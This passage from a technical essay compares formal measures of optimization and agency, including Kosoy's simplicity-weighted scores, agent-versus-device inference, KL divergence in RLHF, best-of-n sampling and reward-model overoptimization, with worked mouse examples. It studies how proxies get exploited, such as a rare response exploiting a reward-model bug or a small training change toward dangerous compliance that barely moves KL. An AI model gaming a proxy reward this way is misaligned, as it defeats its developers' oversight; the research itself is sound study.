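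Goals raise a similar problem, because we can always invent one that rewards exactly what a system does, such as lying still in the case of a stone. Vanessa Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that the system's policy is then optimal whatever beliefs about the environment we ascribe to it. Kosoy says that Armstrong and Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that we essentially can't infer a goal from behaviour alone. Kosoy thinks we can if we penalize goals with long descriptions. An invented goal like this has to spell out the system's whole policy, so its description is about as long as the policy's.

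### Short programs get more weight

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. If a mouse goes left a million times, the record of its moves has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits.

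The Solomonoff prior turns these lengths into probabilities by giving a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. Usually no program is allowed to be the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1. This weighting largely solves the problem of the thousand gaits. Specifying one of them takes about 10 extra bits, so each gets about a thousandth of the weight of "always go left", and all of them together add only about as much weight as that policy already has.

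A mixture of all programs with these weights is also a good predictor, because it gives any sequence at least $2^{-\ell}$ times the probability that an $\ell$-bit program gives it. If a 100-bit program correctly describes a system's behaviour, encoding that behaviour with the mixture therefore takes at most 100 bits more than encoding it with the program, however long we watch.

### Kosoy's measure

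Kosoy and Alexander Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, define the intelligence of an agent by asking how likely a randomly drawn policy is to do at least as well. They work with losses and with a more general kind of uncertainty than probability, but in terms of expected utility the formula is

$$g(\pi \mid U) = \log_2 \frac{1}{\Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\big]}.$$

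Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $U$ is the utility function, and $\xi$ is a default distribution over policies, for which they suggest a simplicity prior.

This is a tail probability, as in Yudkowsky's optimization power, but over policies instead of outcomes. Yudkowsky's score for plans has the same form but does not specify the default distribution. As with outcomes, a policy can score above zero by luck, and a policy drawn at random from the prior has an average score of at most 1.44 bits.

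To see how the score depends on the prior, we can give the mouse's four strategies weights by hand:

| Prior | Left | Right | Toward cheese | Away | Score of our mouse | Score of a coin-tossing mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all equal | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.42 bits |
| fixed moves are simple | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.19 bits |
| following a smell is simple | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 bit | 0.42 bits |

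Our mouse has an expected utility of 0.6. Of the four strategies, only going toward the cheese does at least as well, so the score is minus the logarithm of that strategy's weight. A perfect mouse gets the same score, because no strategy in the prior falls between going toward the cheese every time and doing no better than chance. The coin-tossing mouse has an expected utility of 0, and every strategy except running away does at least as well.

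Which strategies count as simple depends on the language we describe them in. A language for programming wind-up toys would have a short command for going left, while one for programming insects might have a short command for following a smell.

### Paying for the goal

If we don't know the goal, we have to search for one that makes the policy look good, and a free search would always succeed. Kosoy therefore subtracts the complexity of the goal. The agent's beliefs need the same treatment, because any behaviour looks sensible if we assume that the agent expects a disaster whenever it does something else. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* represents these beliefs by a universal computer $M$, whose Solomonoff prior serves as the agent's prior over environments. The score is then

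$$g'(\pi) = \sup_{U, M} \Big( g(\pi \mid U, M) - K(U, M) \Big),$$

where the supremum picks the most favourable goal and beliefs.

In the mouse example, we can ignore beliefs and suppose that the goal of getting cheese takes 1 bit to describe. Under the prior that favours fixed moves, our mouse has a net score of 3 − 1 = 2 bits. A mouse that always goes left would score 1.42 bits for the goal of going left, but describing this goal takes as many bits as describing the strategy, so its net score is zero. Under the prior that favours following smells, our mouse's net score is also zero.

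Subtracting the goal's complexity prevents us from getting a high score by choosing the goal afterwards. Suppose we draw a policy from the prior and then pick the goal that gives it the highest net score. For a single goal of complexity $k$, the chance that the policy scores at least $n + k$ bits before the subtraction is at most $2^{-(n+k)}$. The factors $2^{-k}$ sum to at most 1 over all goals, so the chance that any goal gives a net score of at least $n$ bits is at most $2^{-n}$. For 20 bits, this chance is less than one in a million, even with a free choice of goal. This makes precise Yudkowsky's suggestion that we should count the bits it takes to describe a goal.

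Kosoy slightly prefers a variant, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), which replaces the tail probability with the length of the shortest program that does at least as well:

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U, M} \Big( \min_{\pi' \text{ at least as good}} K(\pi') - K(U, M) \Big).$$

That shortest program contributes to the tail probability, so $g$ is at least as large as $g'$, up to a constant. Whether the two always agree up to a constant is an open problem.

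A policy's ADAM score can't exceed the length of its own program, again up to a constant, because the policy itself is one of those that do at least as well as it does. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. A long table of random moves has high complexity, but most such tables probably aren't goal-directed. Kosoy conjectures that if a program generates policies from coin tosses, their average score is at most about the length of the program.

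ADAM ignores how long a program takes to run, so it can badly underrate a skilled agent. A network that plays Go well may have millions of weights. But a short program that searches every possible continuation of the game plays at least as well, although it wouldn't finish before the end of the universe. The network's score for the goal of winning at Go is therefore no more than the length of this search program minus the length of the goal. Both have to contain the rules of Go, so the difference is little more than the length of the search procedure. Kosoy expects to eventually replace $K$ with a complexity measure suited to agents with limited computing power.

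### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses simplicity to compare two explanations of a system, as a device that follows a rule from inputs to outputs and as an agent that does whatever best serves a goal. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path directly, whereas a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. The network inside AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is simpler to describe by its goal of winning than by its rule, which is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple.

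Each explanation is a weighted mixture. If $x$ is the sequence of inputs and $y$ the sequence of outputs,

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x).$$

The device mixture $M_d$ averages over rules $d$, and the agent mixture $M_g$ averages over goals $u$. In the general theory, the weights come from the Solomonoff prior. If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

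$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}.$$

To get from a goal to a prediction $\pi_u$, Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent is ε-greedy. It takes one of the best actions with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and one of the others with probability $\varepsilon$. Unlike MEG's policies, this model makes a disastrous mistake as likely as a harmless one. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ in advance, so they average over all values from 0 to 1. With two actions, one of them best at each step, an agent that takes the best action $k$ times in $T$ steps gets the probability

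$$\pi_u(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}.$$

Suppose our mouse finds the cheese in four of five trials on each side, or 8 of 10 in total. Under the goal of getting cheese, its moves have a probability of 1/(11 × 45) = 1/495. For the device, we can use the kind of rule in their experiments, which learns separately how often each action follows each input. This rule gives each side's five moves a probability of 1/30, and all ten a probability of 1/900. The odds are 1.8 to 1 in favour of an agent, because the agent explanation has only one success rate to learn instead of one for each side.

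After 100 trials with the same success rates, the odds are only 5 to 1 in favour of an agent over a device, although the odds for an agent over a coin toss are 23 million to 1. A rule like "turn toward the smell" explains the behaviour almost as well as the goal does, so the mouse is a borderline case, like the thermostat. If the ten trials instead include five successes out of five on the left and three out of five on the right, the odds are 1.4 to 1 in favour of a device. MEG for getting the cheese is the same for both records. But a mouse that usually runs away from the cheese still looks just as much like an agent that wants it, because the average includes agents that make the wrong choice 80% of the time.

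### Balloons in a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the comparison in a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moves up, down, left or right, and the experimenter chooses its path. A device sees only what is directly in front of it and remembers its last move. This gives 24 possible situations and more than $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons, with equal prior weight on each. The table gives the cost of each explanation, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the path, so lower is better:

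| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 nats | 37.5 nats |
| turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 nats | 45.6 nats |
| goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 nats | 11.3 nats |
| takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 nats | 72.0 nats |
| heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 nats | 30.3 nats |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 nats | 144.1 nats |

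The results mostly match what an observer would say. A path straight to a balloon favours the agent explanation by about 940 to one. Even the long detour counts as goal-directed, because the balloon is hard to reach and no simple rule leads there. For the path that changes direction halfway, the agent explanation has to allow for a change of goal. Otherwise, its total rises to 92.1 nats and the device explanation is favoured.

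On the random path, both explanations predict the moves worse than guessing uniformly among the four options, which has a total log loss of 138.6 nats over 100 steps. The formula still gives a 92% probability that the system is a device, because it assumes that every system is either a device or an agent.

The choice of goals also matters. Orseau and colleagues find the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" a simpler description of the wall-following triangle than the goal of avoiding walls, though they admit that the goal is a tempting description. Their experiment never compares the two, because their list of goals contains only balloons. It also doesn't test the Solomonoff prior, since they chose both the goals and the form of the rules by hand.

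### What simplicity costs

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. If one could, we could use it in a short program that searches for the first string with a complexity above a million bits and prints it. That program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, a contradiction. We can show that an object is simple by finding a short program for it, but failing to find one doesn't show that the object is complex. So we can't confirm a high ADAM score by searching for shorter programs that do as well and finding none.

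Complexity also depends on the programming language. For any two universal languages, adding a translator to the front of a program in one turns it into a program in the other, so complexities differ by at most a constant. A similar bound applies to Kosoy's tail probability when the goal and beliefs are fixed. If two priors differ by at most a factor of $2^c$ on every policy, their tail probabilities also differ by at most that factor, and the scores differ by at most $c$ bits. In the mouse example, going toward the cheese has four times as much weight when following a smell is simple as it does when fixed moves are simple, and the score differs by 2 bits.

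Weighting by simplicity therefore moves the arbitrariness into the choice of language, but it also limits how much that choice can change the measure. With a uniform default there is no such limit, since we can always divide the alternatives more finely. Kosoy contrasts ADAM, which also changes by at most a constant when the language changes, with the measure that Legg and Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which is essentially an agent's expected reward under the Solomonoff prior. There is no useful bound on how much their measure changes with the language.

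The limit is more helpful for large scores. A translator between two ordinary programming languages can easily take thousands of bits. A score of a million bits would still be meaningful after a change of language, but the mouse's score of 3 bits would not.

The constant is a bigger problem when we compare agents with devices. Orseau and colleagues note that, under the Solomonoff prior, the devices include an interpreter that takes a goal and computes what an agent would do. Describing an agent as a device therefore makes the description longer by at most the length of this interpreter, so the evidence for an agent can never exceed that many bits, however long we watch. Conversely, the contrived goals let us describe a deterministic device as an agent whose goal rewards following the device's rule. This takes a few extra bits, plus a slowly growing number of bits for learning that the error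 rate is zero.

One way to avoid this is to use the speed prior, which also penalizes programs for the time they take to run, so a device is penalized for the interpreter's planning. But the agent explanation isn't penalized for its planning, so almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, giving a goal of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$. They don't derive the factor of 2, and a different factor could make a borderline device count as an agent.

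The language can also affect which goal we infer. Kosoy accepts that a rock has no canonical utility function, but expects the inferred goal to become stable as the score grows. The extreme case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which maximizes expected utility under the Solomonoff prior with unlimited computing power. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI follows the same policy for two utility functions, then around any given history one function is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. Kosoy later added that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

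## Divergence from a base model in language model training

Every measure so far depends on a default that somebody has to choose. Developers of language models already have one. Before they train a model toward a goal, they save a copy, which assigns a probability to every possible text. They routinely report how far training has moved the model from this copy, and they treat that distance as the amount of optimization applied.

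The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people which of two responses is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and too much optimization produces responses that score well without being good, such as long, confident, unhelpful answers. As of 2026, most implementations therefore subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence of the trained model from its starting point, here called the base model. This gives the objective the same form as Ortega and Braun's free utility.

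To estimate the divergence, developers sample responses from the trained model. For each one, they subtract its log-probability under the base model from its log-probability under the trained model, then average the differences. They don't need to rank the responses or know what the training was for.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a reason to treat this divergence as an amount of optimization. If we sample from the base model until a response falls in a target set of probability $P$, each response in the set becomes $1/P$ times as likely, so the divergence is $\ln(1/P)$. Like the search cost of Ortega and colleagues, this matches Yudkowsky's score if the target set contains every response at least as good as a given one.

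### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses from the base model, optimizes the output without changing the model.

To find the divergence, we replace each score by its rank $u$, the share of base model responses that score lower. If the score is continuous, there are no ties, and $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for the base model. The best of $n$ responses ranks below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its rank has density $n u^{n-1}$. The procedure looks at nothing but the score, so the divergence between ranks is the whole divergence:

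$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The second integral is $-1/n$. For $n = 16$, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats.

Researchers used this formula for years as if it were always exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound when the number of possible responses is finite. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other, like our mouse's default. If a coin-tossing mouse tries 16 times and keeps its best result, it fails once in 65,536 cases. The divergence is 0.693 nats, just below $\ln 2$, and more attempts cannot raise it above $\ln 2$. The formula gives 1.84 nats and grows without limit as attempts increase.

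Ties cause the difference. If we break them by attaching a random number to each response and preferring the higher number, the formula is exact for the response and its number together. By the data-processing inequality, dropping the number can lower the divergence but cannot raise it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses the same inequality to extend the bound beyond finite sets of responses.

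For long responses, the error is usually negligible. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $n = 16$ and no response more likely than one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats. The error can be large when the score is only pass or fail. If the base model passes a test 10% of the time, the divergence can't exceed $\ln 10$ = 2.30 nats, however many attempts we allow.

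### The same procedure on Yudkowsky's scale

Yudkowsky's score for a response is $-\ln T$, where $T$ is the probability that the base model does at least as well. For a single base model response, $T$ is uniform, and $-\ln T$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The score of the best of $n$ responses is therefore the largest of $n$ independent exponential variables.

We can find its average by imagining $n$ light bulbs whose lifetimes follow this distribution. The first failure comes after $1/n$ on average. An exponential lifetime has no memory, so the remaining $n-1$ bulbs are as good as new, and the next failure takes another $1/(n-1)$. The last bulb takes 1. The expected score is the sum of these waits:

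$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}.$$

For $n = 16$, that is 3.38 nats. Without ties, the two measures compare as follows:

| Responses sampled | KL divergence | Expected Yudkowsky score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 1 nat |
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 1.5 nats |
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 2.08 nats |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 3.38 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 7.49 nats |
| 60,000 | 10.00 nats | 11.58 nats |

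The numbers differ because Yudkowsky's score depends on how rare a result is, while the divergence depends on how much likelier the procedure made it. A response in the top millionth of base model responses scores at least 13.8 nats on Yudkowsky's scale. But keeping the best of 16 makes any response at most 16 times as likely, so the log-likelihood ratio that the divergence averages is never more than $\ln 16$ = 2.77 nats. A response exactly at the edge of the top sixteenth scores 2.77 nats on Yudkowsky's scale, but best-of-16 makes it only about 6.1 times as likely, a log-likelihood ratio of 1.80 nats.

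The first row shows that luck accounts for 1 nat of the gap. Subtracting it leaves 2.38 nats, which is still more than the divergence of 1.84 nats. The divergence is the lower of the two for any procedure that consistently favours better responses.

Best-of-$n$ diverges from the base model by close to the minimum possible for its win rate. With 16 samples and no ties, it beats a fresh response from the base model 16 times out of 17. If we take a response's rank as its reward, the exponential policy that solves the KL-penalized objective reaches the same win rate with a divergence of 1.833 nats, compared with 1.835 for best-of-16. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a variant that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution is never more than 0.007 nats above the minimum.

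### Gold and proxy rewards

In the best-known experiment with this measure, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*) studied how far one can optimize a proxy before the true objective suffers. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against a proxy, using either best-of-$n$ or reinforcement learning, and evaluated the results with the gold model.

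The gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the proxy. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the base model's score at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to $n$ = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then tested it on $n$ = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the prediction held.

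Part of the shortfall comes from selecting for errors in the proxy. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, the gold score rises on average by only half as much as the proxy score. But in that model the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping.

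Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL. They concluded that KL gives clean trends within one method but shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods, even when the base model is the same.

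### Style counts too

Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting the reward. Suppose our base model is the coin-tossing mouse, which also starts with its left paw half the time. Training teaches it to find the cheese 80% of the time, which adds 0.278 bits. If it also ends up always starting with its left paw, that adds 1 bit. The divergence is now 1.278 bits, less than a quarter of which comes from finding the cheese more often.

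Changes in wording also add to the divergence. Suppose a language model has ten independent choices between two equally common phrasings, such as "Certainly" or "Sure", and training makes it always pick the same phrasing for each choice. This adds 6.93 nats, more than choosing the best of a thousand responses would, even if none of the ten choices affects the reward model's score.

In general, the divergence is the sum of the divergence between the two distributions of scores and the average divergence between the two models' distributions over responses with the same score. The second term is zero for best-of-$n$ because it chooses responses only by score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, which can make the second term positive.

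We could report only the first part, but it is hard to measure after heavy optimization. If the trained model's typical responses fall in a range the base model reaches with probability $e^{-10}$, we need about 22,000 base model samples to see one. We also need to decide which score to use. Lambert describes style as a large part of what RLHF contributes, and people who prefer a warm answer to a blunt one are rewarding style. When people reward style, a change of tone belongs in the first part.

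Conversely, a small, well-targeted change can be dangerous but barely raise the average divergence. Suppose the base model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time, and the trained model always does. The divergence on that request is 4.6 nats. If the request makes up one in a million prompts, it adds only 0.0000046 nats to the average.

### How much reward a nat can buy

Later work has explained the square root in the fitted curves. If rewards under the base model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, Mroueh shows that no method can gain more than

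$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Doubling the largest possible gain requires four times the divergence. For best-of-16 with normally distributed rewards, the bound is $1.92\sigma$ and the actual gain is $1.77\sigma$. The bound applies to whichever reward we measure, so a method that diverges partly through changes in style that don't raise that reward falls further below it.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that if the proxy's errors have heavy tails, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the base model. For example, suppose one response in a million exploits a bug in the proxy and gets a score of a billion. Increasing its probability to one in a thousand raises the average proxy score from about a thousand to about a million but adds only 0.006 nats of KL divergence, so a KL penalty hardly discourages it.

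The same divergence can also have different effects on different models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a training method that rewards randomness instead of penalizing distance from the base model. A model with 2.8 billion parameters showed severe overoptimization at divergences where models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did not collapse.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, responses have independent, normally distributed rewards, a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the developer has $M$ comparisons. The gain is then at most

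$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contains no information about the others, so the developer can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget of about $\ln(pM)$, so ten times as much data raises the budget by roughly 2.3 nats.

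They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. But $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so these data hardly distinguish the predicted curve from a plain logarithm. The evidence for the square root is stronger for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when they replaced best-of-$n$ with the exponential policy, which they approximated by reweighting samples from the base model. They didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning, so their results don't contradict the finding that reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently.

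According to Lambert, many developers have dropped the penalty on divergence from the base model when training reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, because rewards based on checkable answers are less prone to overoptimization and the models need room to explore.

### How many bits the designer must supply

Aouad and colleagues' limit on data raises the question of how much information a proxy must carry about the true reward before an agent can safely maximize the proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on this information, in bits.

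In their model, a designer's true reward $r^*$ gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent receives only a proxy $\hat r$. It knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare its performance with two baselines:

- $V_0$ is the best expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. A robot with random controls falls over and does little harm.
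- $\bar V$ is the best expected true reward from competently maximizing a reward function that contains no information about the true one. The standard deviation of the resulting true reward is $\bar\sigma$.

They are interested in cases where $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are close to zero and $V_0$ is much higher, so competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal is worse than incompetence. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$.

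The theorem has three conditions. The agent's expected true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, the true reward is independent of which distributions over outcomes the agent can bring about, and the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. Then

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; D\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

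$\mathrm{Bern}(v)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $v$. The attainability $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could produce outcome $o$, averaged over the possible environments.

Marklund and colleagues explain the bound with a special case. They divide the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group. Because the rewards are independent, each group needs its own information, and the amounts of information add up.

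If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, and no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the divergence is 3.98 bits, so the designer must convey about 4 million bits. Each comparison carries at most one bit, so the largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues, with 300,000 comparisons, would be too small. But 4 million bits is only half a megabyte, and the bound becomes prohibitive only with more extreme numbers. Marklund and colleagues argue that such numbers are realistic. For an AI agent that maintains an energy grid's software, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a plan for every contingency would have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

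The most doubtful assumption is that rewards are independent, because it means an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about other blackouts. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by letting classes of outcomes share a reward, and replaces the attainability of an outcome with that of a class. If some class is attainable half the time, the bound in the example drops from 4 million bits to 8. Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, so a class may be hardly more attainable than a single member. That seems plausible for narrow classes, but less so for a class as broad as "the grid keeps running much as it does today", which a competent agent could bring about in almost any environment.

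They also prove that a limited agent can benefit from even a poor proxy. They limit the agent with a KL penalty like the one in RLHF, using the best uninformed policies as the default. If some of these policies may turn out better than others, then for any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy conveying no more than that lets the agent do better than $V_0$ at some penalty strength. The theorem doesn't determine how strong the penalty should be.

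## Where the measures agree and where they come apart

The table below lists the mouse's scores, along with those of the coin-tossing mouse and the mouse that goes the wrong way 80% of the time. It also includes mutual information, which the Touchette-Lloyd theorem uses. All scores are in bits.

| Measure | Our mouse | Coin-tossing mouse | Wrong-way mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected optimization power | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
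| Code length saved, utilities ±1 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 |
| Code length saved, utilities ±2 | 1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Least-change measure | 0.322 | 0 | −0.278 |
| Entropy removed | 0.278 | 0 | 0.278 |
| Mutual information | 0.278 | 0 | 0.278 |
| MEG | 0.278 | 0 | 0.278 |
| Simplicity-weighted score, four equal strategies | 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| KL divergence from the default | 0.278 | 0 | 0.278 |

The entropy removed, the mutual information, MEG and the KL divergence agree on all three mice. We need a less tidy example to find out whether they are related.

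### Why 0.278 keeps appearing

All four measures subtract 0.722 bits from one bit, but the quantities they subtract are different:

| Measure | The one bit | The 0.722 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy removed | uncertainty about where the cheese is | uncertainty about whether the mouse gets it |
| Mutual information | uncertainty about the mouse's move | uncertainty about the move once we know where the cheese is |
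| KL divergence from the default | randomness of a coin toss | randomness of the mouse's move once we know where the cheese is |
| MEG | randomness of the uniform policy | randomness of the most random policy that does as well |

These quantities match because the example is symmetric. The cheese is on each side half the time, the mouse goes to each side half the time, and it is equally accurate on both. The agreement ends if we make the mouse perfect on the left and 60% accurate on the right, or put the cheese on the left 70% of the time:

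| Measure | Original example | Perfect on the left, 60% on the right | Cheese on the left 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy removed | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.159 |
| Mutual information | 0.278 | 0.396 | 0.236 |
| KL divergence from the default | 0.278 | 0.515 | 0.278 |
| MEG | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 |

Three of the measures can still be ranked. The KL divergence of a policy from a coin toss is the mutual information plus the divergence of the mouse's overall left-right frequencies from a coin toss. The second term is never negative, so the mutual information can't exceed the KL divergence. The mouse that is perfect on the left goes left 70% of the time, which accounts for 0.119 of its 0.515 bits, and the other 0.396 bits are mutual information. The Touchette-Lloyd theorem implies that the entropy removed can't exceed the mutual information in this environment, because no blind mouse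 can remove any.

MEG can be smaller or larger than mutual information. It is smaller for the mouse that is perfect on the left. But a mouse that always goes left has an MEG of one bit for being on the left, even though it has no mutual information with the cheese's position.

### MEG is a least change too

We already know that for a single decision, MEG depends on a policy only through its expected utility. This is also true in any Markov decision process with a known utility function. MacDermott and colleagues don't state it as a result, but it follows from their formula for adjusting the rationality parameter β, which involves the agent only through its expected utility. Every prediction starts as a uniform guess at β = 0, so two policies with equal expected utility have the same advantage over a uniform guess at every β, and the same maximum. In symbols,

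$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \big\{ \beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \Lambda(\beta) \big\},$$

where Λ depends on the environment and the utility function but not on the agent. For a single decision,

$$\Lambda(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_s \ln\Big( \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_d e^{\beta u(d,s)} \Big).$$

To get from this to Garrabrant's idea, we compare an arbitrary policy $\pi'$ with the uniform policy. Taking the logarithm of the exponential formula gives

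$$\mathbb{E}_s D(\pi' \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[u] - \Lambda(\beta) + \mathbb{E}_s D(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

If we consider only policies with the same expected utility as the agent, and choose β so that $\pi_\beta$ is one of them, then only the last term varies. That term is zero when $\pi' = \pi_\beta$, so the agent's MEG is the smallest divergence from uniform play among policies that achieve its expected utility.

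Finding the closest distribution that meets a given condition is a textbook problem called information projection. The identity is also well known. Marklund and colleagues use a version of it to show that an agent with a KL penalty has exactly one best policy. The paper on MEG doesn't mention the connection to least change.

Garrabrant's measure puts the default first in the KL divergence, as $D(\text{default} \,\|\, p')$, whereas MEG puts it second, so the mouse scores 0.322 bits on Garrabrant's measure and 0.278 on MEG. The scores also differ for the agent that always gets the middle of three outcomes that are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. If each outcome has its own action, this agent scores 0.138 bits on Garrabrant's measure and 0.123 on MEG.

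The order matters most near perfection, where MEG is at most 1 bit for the mouse but the least-change score goes to infinity. It hardly matters for small improvements: a mouse that gets the cheese 60% of the time scores 0.0290 bits on MEG and 0.0294 on the least-change measure. As the gain in expected utility shrinks, both scores, in nats, approach half the square of that gain, measured in standard deviations of the default. Our mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time gains 0.6 standard deviations, so this rule gives 0.18 nats, or 0.26 bits, which is close to its MEG.

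The last term of the identity measures the part of an agent's behaviour that departs from randomness without serving the goal, which Garrabrant would call wasted motion. For the mouse that is perfect on the left, 0.278 of the 0.515 bits are MEG and the other 0.236 are waste (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). If the mouse had spread the same divergence evenly over both sides, it could have got the cheese 89% of the time. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for any default. A policy that gets nearly the highest expected reward possible for its divergence must be close to the exponential policy.

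### Optimization power over many trials

Averaged over single trials, the mouse's optimization power is 0.8 bits, nearly three times its MEG. Most of this difference disappears if we score a long record of trials as one outcome. We rank records by the total amount of cheese, and the default is a mouse that tosses a coin each time:

| Trials | Successes | Score of the record | Score per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
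| 5 | 4 | 2.42 bits | 0.483 bits |
| 10 | 8 | 4.19 bits | 0.419 bits |
| 100 | 80 | 30.7 bits | 0.307 bits |
| 1,000 | 800 | 282.6 bits | 0.283 bits |

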